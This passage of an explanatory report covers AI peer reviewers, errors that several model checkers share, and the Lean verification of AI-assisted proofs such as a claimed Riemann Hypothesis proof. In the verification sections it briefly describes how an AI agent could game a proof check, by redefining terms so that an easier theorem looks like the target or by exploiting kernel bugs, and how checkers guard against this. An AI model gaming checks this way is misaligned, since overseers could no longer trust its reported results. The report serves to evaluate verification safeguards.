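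| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, long prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

A single recall figure for "AI" means little because recall can vary with the model and the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2% of mathematical errors with one prompt and 45% with another, while GPT-5.5 did about equally well with both. Two small models trained on past conference reviews found less than 3% of all errors, even in machine learning papers. On papers without planted errors, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, which suggests that false alarms are a smaller problem than they were for o3.

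The best systems in these tests found at least twice the share of errors that Schroter and colleagues measured for human referees, which was about 30%. But human referees did not review the same papers, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones authors make by accident. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses real errors from mathematics preprints that the authors later corrected. Even with results pooled over eight runs, two AI verifiers missed roughly 40% of the known errors and reported several others per paper that matched no known error.

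Authors find such tools useful but unreliable for checking their own work. Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted to STOC, a conference on the theory of computing, and ICML, a large machine learning conference, and the tool reviewed over 4,700 papers. In follow-up surveys, 12% of the 124 STOC respondents and 35% of the 733 ICML respondents said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Over 90% called the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said it was mostly or entirely factual. An editor may not be able to dismiss a mistaken criticism of a proof as quickly as the proof's author can.

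### Undeclared AI reviews

Many referees already use AI without telling anyone. Pangram, which makes the detection program that Gartenberg and colleagues used, estimated that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 (15,899 of 75,800) were written entirely by AI. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites an earlier analysis, which found that AI had assisted with at least 15.8% of the ICLR reviews it covered. In a recent survey that Verma cites, more than half of researchers said they use AI tools when reviewing.

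Pangram's number is an estimate, because it relies on software that infers authorship from the text. It may also understate AI's influence, because a referee can take a judgement from a model and put it in their own words. Jayaram and colleagues say the ICLR reviews violated conference policy, but Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that allow referees to write reviews with language models.

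ICML 2026 had two sets of rules for referees, one of which banned any use of language models. To enforce the ban, the organisers sent out watermarked copies of the papers. They flagged about 1% of all reviews, written by referees who had explicitly agreed to the ban, and rejected 497 papers as a result, about 2% of submissions. A watermark catches only some kinds of use, so other referees may also have broken the ban.

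When referees hide their use of AI, an editor may count three favourable reports as three opinions even though two came from the same model. AI reviews also tend to be generic. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude's reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

### When several checkers share a blind spot

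As AI writes more papers, AI reviewers will often be judging the work of other models. When one checker is unreliable, a natural response is to add more. If three checkers each miss 20% of flaws, and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of flaws will get past all three.

Now suppose that 10% of flaws are invisible to every checker, perhaps because the models all learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbooks. Each checker still misses 20% of flaws, made up of the invisible 10% and one ninth of the rest. Three together miss the invisible 10% plus about 0.1% (0.9 × (1/9)³), for a total of 10.1%, more than twelve times as many as before. In general, if each checker misses a share *m* of flaws and a share *s* is invisible to all, then *n* checkers together miss *s* + (1 − *s*)((*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ, which never falls below *s*.

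| Checkers | Flaws missed if errors are independent | Flaws missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Correlated errors, the mistakes that several checkers share, matter most when few submissions are sound. If only 20% are sound and each flawed paper has a single fatal flaw, then 97% of the papers that pass three independent checkers are sound. If the checkers share a blind spot, only 71% are.

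In the SPOT results, o3 found 18.4% of the errors with one attempt and 37.8% with four. If the attempts had been independent, four would have found about 56%. One reason for the shortfall is that o3 never found any of the 27 duplicated images, which made up almost a third of the errors.

Different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong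 option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Panels of AI judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to, using the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *φ* at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. The corresponding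 figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, so people also share errors, but less.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, on which people also disagree, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a somewhat better result for a different panel, whose ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

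These are mostly short questions with known answers, while reviewing a paper is more open-ended. Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured overlap in actual reviews and found the same pattern. When they paired criticisms from two AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two human referees.

The benchmarks in the previous section also depend on AI judges. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models to decide whether a review had found a planted error, and the panel was unanimous 93.5% of the time. Checking whether a review mentions a known error is much easier than finding the error, so the verdicts are probably correct. But agreement among the models doesn't prove they are right, and the researchers compared the panel with a human on only one paper.

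### Do models favour their own output?

A model may judge AI-written work too generously, especially if it wrote the work itself. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more often a judge model preferred text from its own model or family than human judges did. It then subtracted the same gap between six unrelated models and the human judges. Some preference remained for most pairs of models and most criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this preference persists when judges mark against a fixed list of criteria, and that it is stronger when a judge recognises the text as its own.

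Other researchers think that much of this effect is an artefact. A strong model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better, and an uncertain judge can appear biased by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known experiments with a control for uncertainty, and found that uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. After the correction, 44% of the experiments showed no self-preference or the opposite bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) likewise finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing, and attributes the effect to a general preference for AI-written text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers also preferred AI-written papers, and this preference was associated with stylistic features such as shorter sentences and longer words.

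If models from different companies share a taste in prose, having one review another's work does not remove the bias. In Maier's experiment with 936 agents, for example, two AI judges rated the agents' papers above human preprints for rigour, and part of that lead could come from the judges' taste in prose.

### What other models, tools and people add

Adding a different model helps most when it can do something the first cannot. In SPOT, GPT-4.1 was much weaker than o3 overall, but it found 44% of the duplicated images in four attempts, while o3 found none. Running both four times would raise the share of errors found from 38% to about 51%, but only if the editor follows up every problem that either model reports. A majority vote would have discarded GPT-4.1's image findings. Majority voting also discarded correct answers on Colombian law, where at least one of the 15 models was right on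 98.4% of the questions. Following up every report takes time, since each extra model adds false alarms.

Tools help when they give a model something it cannot work out from memory. In the astrophysics test, letting Claude run code and open files raised its recall from 79% to 91% for numerical errors and from 55% to 71% for mathematical ones. Skepthical found 47% of the citation errors, while no other system exceeded 27%, because it had to retrieve and read the cited papers. It did not have this advantage on machine learning papers, where the best models without retrieval found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have already learned that literature.

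A reliable check is less useful when a panel of models counts it as just one vote among many. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports an experiment in which seven models judged proposed solutions and a separate verification signal replaced one model's vote. Accuracy improved only where the panel was so evenly split that one vote could change the outcome, which was true of just 199 of the panel's 569 errors. In the other 370, the majority would have outvoted a correct check, so a dependable check should be able to overrule the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) does something similar by identifying cases in which judges have likely accepted the same false claim and sending them to be checked against sources. Where it applies, a proof assistant is an even stronger check, because it mechanically checks every step of a formal proof.

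People can also catch what the models miss. Three AI checkers with a shared blind spot leave 10.1% of flaws undetected, and a fourth such checker would lower that only to 10.0%. A human referee who catches only 30% of flaws, but whose misses are unrelated to the models', would lower it to 7.1%. Some evidence suggests that people notice different problems. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human referees' criticisms, although the limit of five criticisms each accounts for part of the difference.

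Editors could save time by having experts recheck only a random sample of the papers that AI checkers pass. Suppose the checkers pass 1,000 papers, of which 100 are flawed. If experts carefully recheck 50, they will find about five flawed ones. Spot checks therefore remove few errors, but they show roughly how many flaws get through and of what kind, which helps editors choose better tools. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend choosing a panel's voting method by testing it on examples with trusted answers. The experts have to do the rechecking themselves, because a referee who passes the paper to a model is prone to miss the same flaws as the AI checkers.

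## What a machine-checked proof establishes

In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. A panel of referees spent years on it and reported that they were almost certain it was correct but could not check all of the calculations. Hales and his collaborators then spent more than a decade rewriting the whole proof so that a computer could check every step. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), he wanted to convince the world that the proof was correct.

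Hales used proof assistants, programs in which people write a proof so that a computer can check it. Writing a statement or proof in a proof assistant's language is called formalisation. In autoformalisation, an AI system does this from ordinary mathematical text. Hales used older software, but most formalisation now uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software works correctly. Volunteers have since built Mathlib, a large Lean library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on.

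### How Lean checks a proof

A very small theorem is enough to show the method. This one is adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*:

```
theorem swap (a b : Prop) (h : a ∧ b) : b ∧ a :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and states that, for any propositions *a* and *b*, if *h* is a proof of "*a* and *b*", then "*b* and *a*" is true. The second line proves this by taking the two parts of *h*, a proof of *a* (h.left) and a proof of *b* (h.right), and putting them in the opposite order.

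Every proof in Lean is an object of this kind, called a proof term, and its type is the statement it proves. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking, works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement of the theorem. Here h.right proves *b* and h.left proves *a*, so the new pair proves "*b* and *a*". If the pair were in the original order, Lean would find a proof of *a* where it needed a proof of *b*, and would reject the proof. A proof with a million steps is a much larger term, but the kernel checks it using the same few rules.

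People rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that build the terms for them. A single tactic, grind, can prove the theorem above. If a tactic has a bug and builds a faulty term, the kernel rejects the term. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The design suits AI well because a language model can write thousands of wrong proofs before it finds a right one, and the kernel rejects the wrong ones however well they are written.

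Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends on what the author assumed. Lean's three standard axioms together allow the reasoning used in ordinary mathematics, but authors can add their own. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will compile the file with only a warning. A proof that relies on either is conditional, so anyone checking a proof has to use Lean to list the axioms it depends on.

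### The Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he believed he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which it equals zero. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis states that all the others have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis is true.

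The note described the argument only in fragments. Alpöge had adapted a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credited Claude with the decisive steps near the end. He published only Lean code, not a conventional paper. The code has 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Reading it at one line per second would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two working years.

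The note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure that many news reports repeated. Alpöge later wrote on X that this was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He had not wanted to attach a machine-written account to such a famous problem and did not think he could write a readable one, so he released only the code. He wrote that the Lean "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles."

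AI-written proofs tend to be longer than they need to be. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) analysed 96 projects from the library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. One way to shorten a proof is to prove each repeated piece once and reuse it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Most of the extra length came from heavier use of automated tactics. Aryal did not study Alpöge's code, but Alpöge expects much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

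Excess length does not make the kernel's check less reliable, but it can make it slower. Even so, independent checkers finished the proof quickly, with nanoda taking about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

### Four checks in one day

On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. The communities applied four criteria from a blog post dated 12 November, eight days before the release, so nobody had designed the test around Alpöge's proof.

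They first asked whether the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct, because Lean cannot check whether a formula means what mathematicians intend. Suppose someone had stated the hypothesis only for zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the year before and which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. This statement excludes the trivial zeros and the input 1, where the zeta function has no finite value.

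Next, they confirmed that the code compiled without errors, which rules out missing files, broken steps and proofs that work only on the author's computer. Dozens of people compiled the whole library and got the same proof export, a file containing only the raw proof terms. But Lean code can compile even if it uses "sorry" to skip a step or adds its own axioms. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not rely on any unproved step or extra assumption.

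Even if the statement in Mathlib is correct and the library works, the library could prove a different theorem. An author, or an AI agent trying to finish a task, could redefine a term so that a theorem looked like the Riemann Hypothesis but meant something easier. To rule this out, the communities wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement. Two independent tools found that statement identical to the theorem Alpöge had proved. Volunteers also confirmed that Alpöge's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, according to Maier.

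Finally, the communities checked the proof terms with several kernels, which different people had written in different programming languages. They used more than one because a bug in a kernel could let a false proof through. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that people have recently found such bugs in Lean, and an AI system that made enough attempts might exploit one. The communities ran the kernels on the proof export, which cannot execute any code, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

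Checking a proof with several kernels protects against error much better than checking it with several language models, because each kernel follows a short set of precise rules, and two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. The main thing all the kernels share is Lean's logic, so a flaw in that logic could lead them all to accept a false proof. To address this risk, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, each come with a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

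The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. But according to Maier, the official kernel had not finished its run over the full export on the morning of 22 November, though it had accepted every module separately and four independently written kernels had accepted the proof. The kernel stage of Comparator, one of the tools that had compared the statements, had not finished either. No checker had rejected the proof, but Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalisation, had said he was waiting for the official kernel's full run.

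Some indirect evidence also suggests that the statement is the right one. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which bounds the sum of a whole number's divisors. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation of this equivalence to prove Robin's inequality, which does not mention the zeta function, and the result passed Comparator in full. A subtly wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have made this derivation fail.

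Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero", according to Maier. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98% or 99% certain the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Referees were about as confident in Hales's proof, but only after years of work.

The certificate covers only what the theorems state. Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathematicians often use the name "Generalised Riemann Hypothesis" for a broader claim that remains unproved.

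### A proof its author cannot yet explain

Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the proof. In a footnote to his note, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own account of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Mint (2026) quotes him as saying that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Before proof assistants, his limited understanding would have been a good reason to doubt the proof, because checking an argument meant following it. It is a much weaker reason once kernels have accepted every step.

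The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. To qualify, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute's website still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved" on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). In December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize and that its rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

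No journal had published a complete, readable account by then, so under the existing rules the institute could not award the prize before the end of 2028. The two-year wait gives specialists time to find errors that referees missed. That safeguard matters less for this proof than for most, but publication and general acceptance also depend on people being able to read the argument. Alpöge plans to write it up properly, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted draft notes on the method.

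### When the paper and the code differ

A readable paper may not contain the same argument as the code published with it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. It showed that a smooth flow can "blow up", or break down within a finite time, when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found that they differ.

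Their clearest example is an estimate in one of the paper's lemmas. The lemma concerns functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. It takes a function *F* and finds another function, *N*⁻¹*F*, whose rate of change in a fixed direction is *F*. The estimate limits how large *N*⁻¹*F* and its derivatives can be. If ‖*G*‖ᵣ is the largest absolute value that *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches, the two versions are:

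- in the paper, ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- in the code, ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*. The code proves a weaker estimate than the paper does, because it needs five additional derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the answer, while the paper needs four.

The difference arises because the code uses a general-purpose result that takes one more derivative than necessary. *F* is a sum of waves, and if *F* has *r* bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency *k* has size at most about 1/*k*ʳ. Finding *N*⁻¹*F* can multiply this by as much as *k*, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by *k*ᵐ. With *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, the wave ends up with size at most about 1/*k*³. A torus has roughly *k* waves with frequency near *k*, so together they contribute at most about 1/*k*², and the sum over all frequencies is finite. The code's result leaves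 1/*k*⁴ instead of 1/*k*³, which takes the extra derivative.

So the paper's estimate also appears to be correct, despite the mismatch. Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean never checked this estimate, so a mathematician who wants to use it in another proof has to check it by hand. They make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is right.

In their other main example, the paper and the code use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure, a step towards showing that two solutions must be identical. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities, while the code's also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

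Such mismatches are a predictable result of how autoformalisation usually works. An AI system receives a theorem stated in Lean and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof, and revises it until Lean accepts it. This process does not reward staying close to the written proof, and if the written proof is wrong, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The Lean proof established that the theorem was true, but the written proof was still wrong.

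A successful check gives good reason to believe the theorem, but little evidence that the argument in an accompanying paper is correct. Someone who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes blow-up is real can rely on the code, provided the formal statement is right. But people who learn the method from the paper, reuse its lemmas or review it for a journal rely on the written argument, and Bastounis and colleagues are right that it needs ordinary peer review.

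### Can a computer check the written argument?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer can solve this translation problem in general. They compare it with the halting problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running, which no algorithm can solve for every program. The halting problem scores 1 on a measure called the Solvability Complexity Index, and they argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose scores infinity.

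Their argument relies on the fact that whether a sentence makes sense can depend on a hard calculation. Suppose a text says "let *s* be a whole-number solution of this equation". This makes sense only if the equation has such a solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

This result covers every possible text, and checking a real paper is much easier. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, yet mathematicians prove theorems every day. An author who introduces a solution to an equation normally shows first that one exists, and a translator can formalise that step too. If a sentence is ambiguous, the translator can flag it or ask the author. The result is also no reason to prefer human referees, unless people can solve problems that no computer can.

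The paper's evidence suggests that finding mismatches is feasible. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the discrepancy in just over three minutes. But they had told it where to look and that they suspected a problem, and they still had to confirm its answers by hand, which they call "highly time consuming". Finding a few mismatches is also much easier than showing that there are none.

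One solution would be to formalise the paper's intermediate statements as well as its main theorem. Someone would state each lemma and numbered estimate in Lean, compare it with the paper, and require the code to prove exactly that version. This would have exposed the difference between four and five derivatives immediately. Individual steps in the proofs could still differ between the paper and the code, but every result that readers might want to reuse would have a machine-checked proof.

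This work would mostly take human time. If a paper had 200 such statements and an expert needed 15 minutes to compare each one, it would take 50 hours, about eight times as long as three two-hour referee reports. That seems reasonable for a famous problem but not for most papers.

### What formalisation costs

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is the best measure of what autoformalisation requires. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor on the final step. Buzzard has led an effort to formalise the proof since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof, which has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*,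 dozens of Claude agents wrote it in eleven days, from 7 to 17 August.

The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. They succeeded after Anthropic gave them a shared platform that kept a map of which theorems they had stated and proved, so each agent could see what to work on next. Humans guided them only with brief remarks about priorities.

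Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool. To check for cheating, he also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, all harmless. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, so he learned almost nothing new about the theorem from the formalisation. He was much more impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of literature so quickly, and he expects formalisation of new research to follow.

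The run generated about six billion output tokens, which are small pieces of text. The Next Web estimates that this cost $300,000, or roughly $10 for each theorem in the final proof, based on a comparable Anthropic model's price of $50 per million tokens. The real cost could be lower, because Anthropic does not pay its own list price, or higher, because the estimate leaves out staff time and the text the agents read.

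If the underlying literature came to 3,000 pages, the price was about $100 a page. At that rate, formalising a 30-page paper would cost $3,000, about seven times what three referee reports are worth at Aczel and colleagues' hourly rate. A paper that builds on mathematics already in Mathlib might cost less, while one in a field that Mathlib barely covers could cost far more. The price may fall quickly. Three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions formalised another major result, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes, in three days.

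Formalisation is most useful when other people can build on it. Mathematicians cannot check every result they use, so they tend to trust authors they know and journals they respect, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. If a result has a formal proof, they can rely on it wherever it appears. Much of this benefit depends on adding the work to Mathlib, which requires definitions and lemmas to be general, readable and consistent with the rest of the library. The Fermat code is more than five times the size of Mathlib and takes nearly twenty times as long to compile.

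None of the code can enter Mathlib in its present form. The library does not accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to spend time on AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor. About 3,000 proposed additions were already open in September, more than 600 of them in the active review queue.

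## Correct results that nobody yet understands

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, sorted into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had written almost all of the text. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

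IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the claims a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s and a proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The second is a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis, and six weeks later Alpöge announced that he had proved the full hypothesis. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

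### What OpenAI and others had checked

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's repository lists 300 of 719 main results as formalised in Lean, or 41.7%, which some reports round to 42%. The total excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI had already withdrawn. No proof assistant had checked the other 419 results.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, one day after the release. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. In all, it changed or withdrew 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) almost immediately. The true error rate is probably higher, because these are only the errors that someone found quickly.

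Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems. If that account is right, OpenAI could have run the audit before publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have released the formalised results first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

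Specialists have looked at only a small part of the collection. Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven struck him as notable, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the unformalised proofs. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said going through it was overwhelming.

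Mathematicians who read the papers found the writing uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he read cited other authors better than before. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

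### Why a correct answer is not enough

A mathematician who learns only that a theorem is true can use the theorem, but cannot apply the method of its proof to other problems. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, adapts Stepanov's 1969 proof of a simpler statement. André Weil had already proved that statement in the 1940s, so Stepanov's work was valuable for its simpler method. If Stepanov had published only a certificate that the statement was true, Alpöge would have had no method to adapt.

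Publishing a proof used to announce a result, identify who deserved credit for it and show that somebody understood it. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, argues that nobody needed to separate these functions when only people who understood a deep theorem could prove it. He cites Henri Poincaré, who wrote that understanding a theory requires knowing the reasons for taking a route as well as knowing that it has no obstacles. A Lean certificate shows that the route has no obstacles but doesn't give the reasons for taking it.

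In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at UCLA, compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surroundings but are not the destination. He said that failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the solution, and that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics. In an earlier interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he said that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect its proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. On that view, mathematicians have yet to extract most of the value of Alpöge's proof from its 17 million lines of code.

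Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for the work of simplifying, explaining and connecting a proof once people know that it is correct. A digested proof can be surprisingly short to describe. Gamburd recounts that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who worked with Alpöge on equations of fluid flow, explained the main ideas of their proof to Tao in a half-hour telephone call. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used AI and Lean, so using a machine need not prevent understanding. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a stricter test of AI mathematics, which is whether its methods are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. Nobody can apply this test until someone has digested the proof.

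### The case for releasing results first

People can use a correct theorem before anyone understands its proof. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, for example, every result that assumed the hypothesis now holds without that assumption. Counterexamples, which Gowers found to be the most common kind of AI success up to August, can save people from years of trying to prove something false, and can also raise new questions. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this "re-opens questions" about how fast such problems can be solved.

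AI may also do much of the explaining. When a committee released the Lean code for another OpenAI proof in November, other groups had AI agents writing explanations of it within hours. Those explanations may not be accurate, though. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code contain different arguments, and an agent's explanation could differ from the code in the same way.

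Michael Douglas, who works on mathematics and physics at Harvard, welcomed the October release as the start of "a new era" and ranked it above OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. But the Association for Human Mathematics called the publication of 700 files at once a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

The argument that the results are immediately useful is convincing for the 300 formalised ones, provided their formal statements are right. It is much weaker for the other 419. A mathematician who builds on one of those risks relying on a false result and has to work through a badly written paper to check it.

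### The declaration and the Advisory Group

Mathematicians had begun to object a month before the release. On 8 September OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and within a week 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They complained that OpenAI had announced the proof too hastily to write the work up properly or cite earlier research. More than 8,000 mathematicians eventually signed the declaration.

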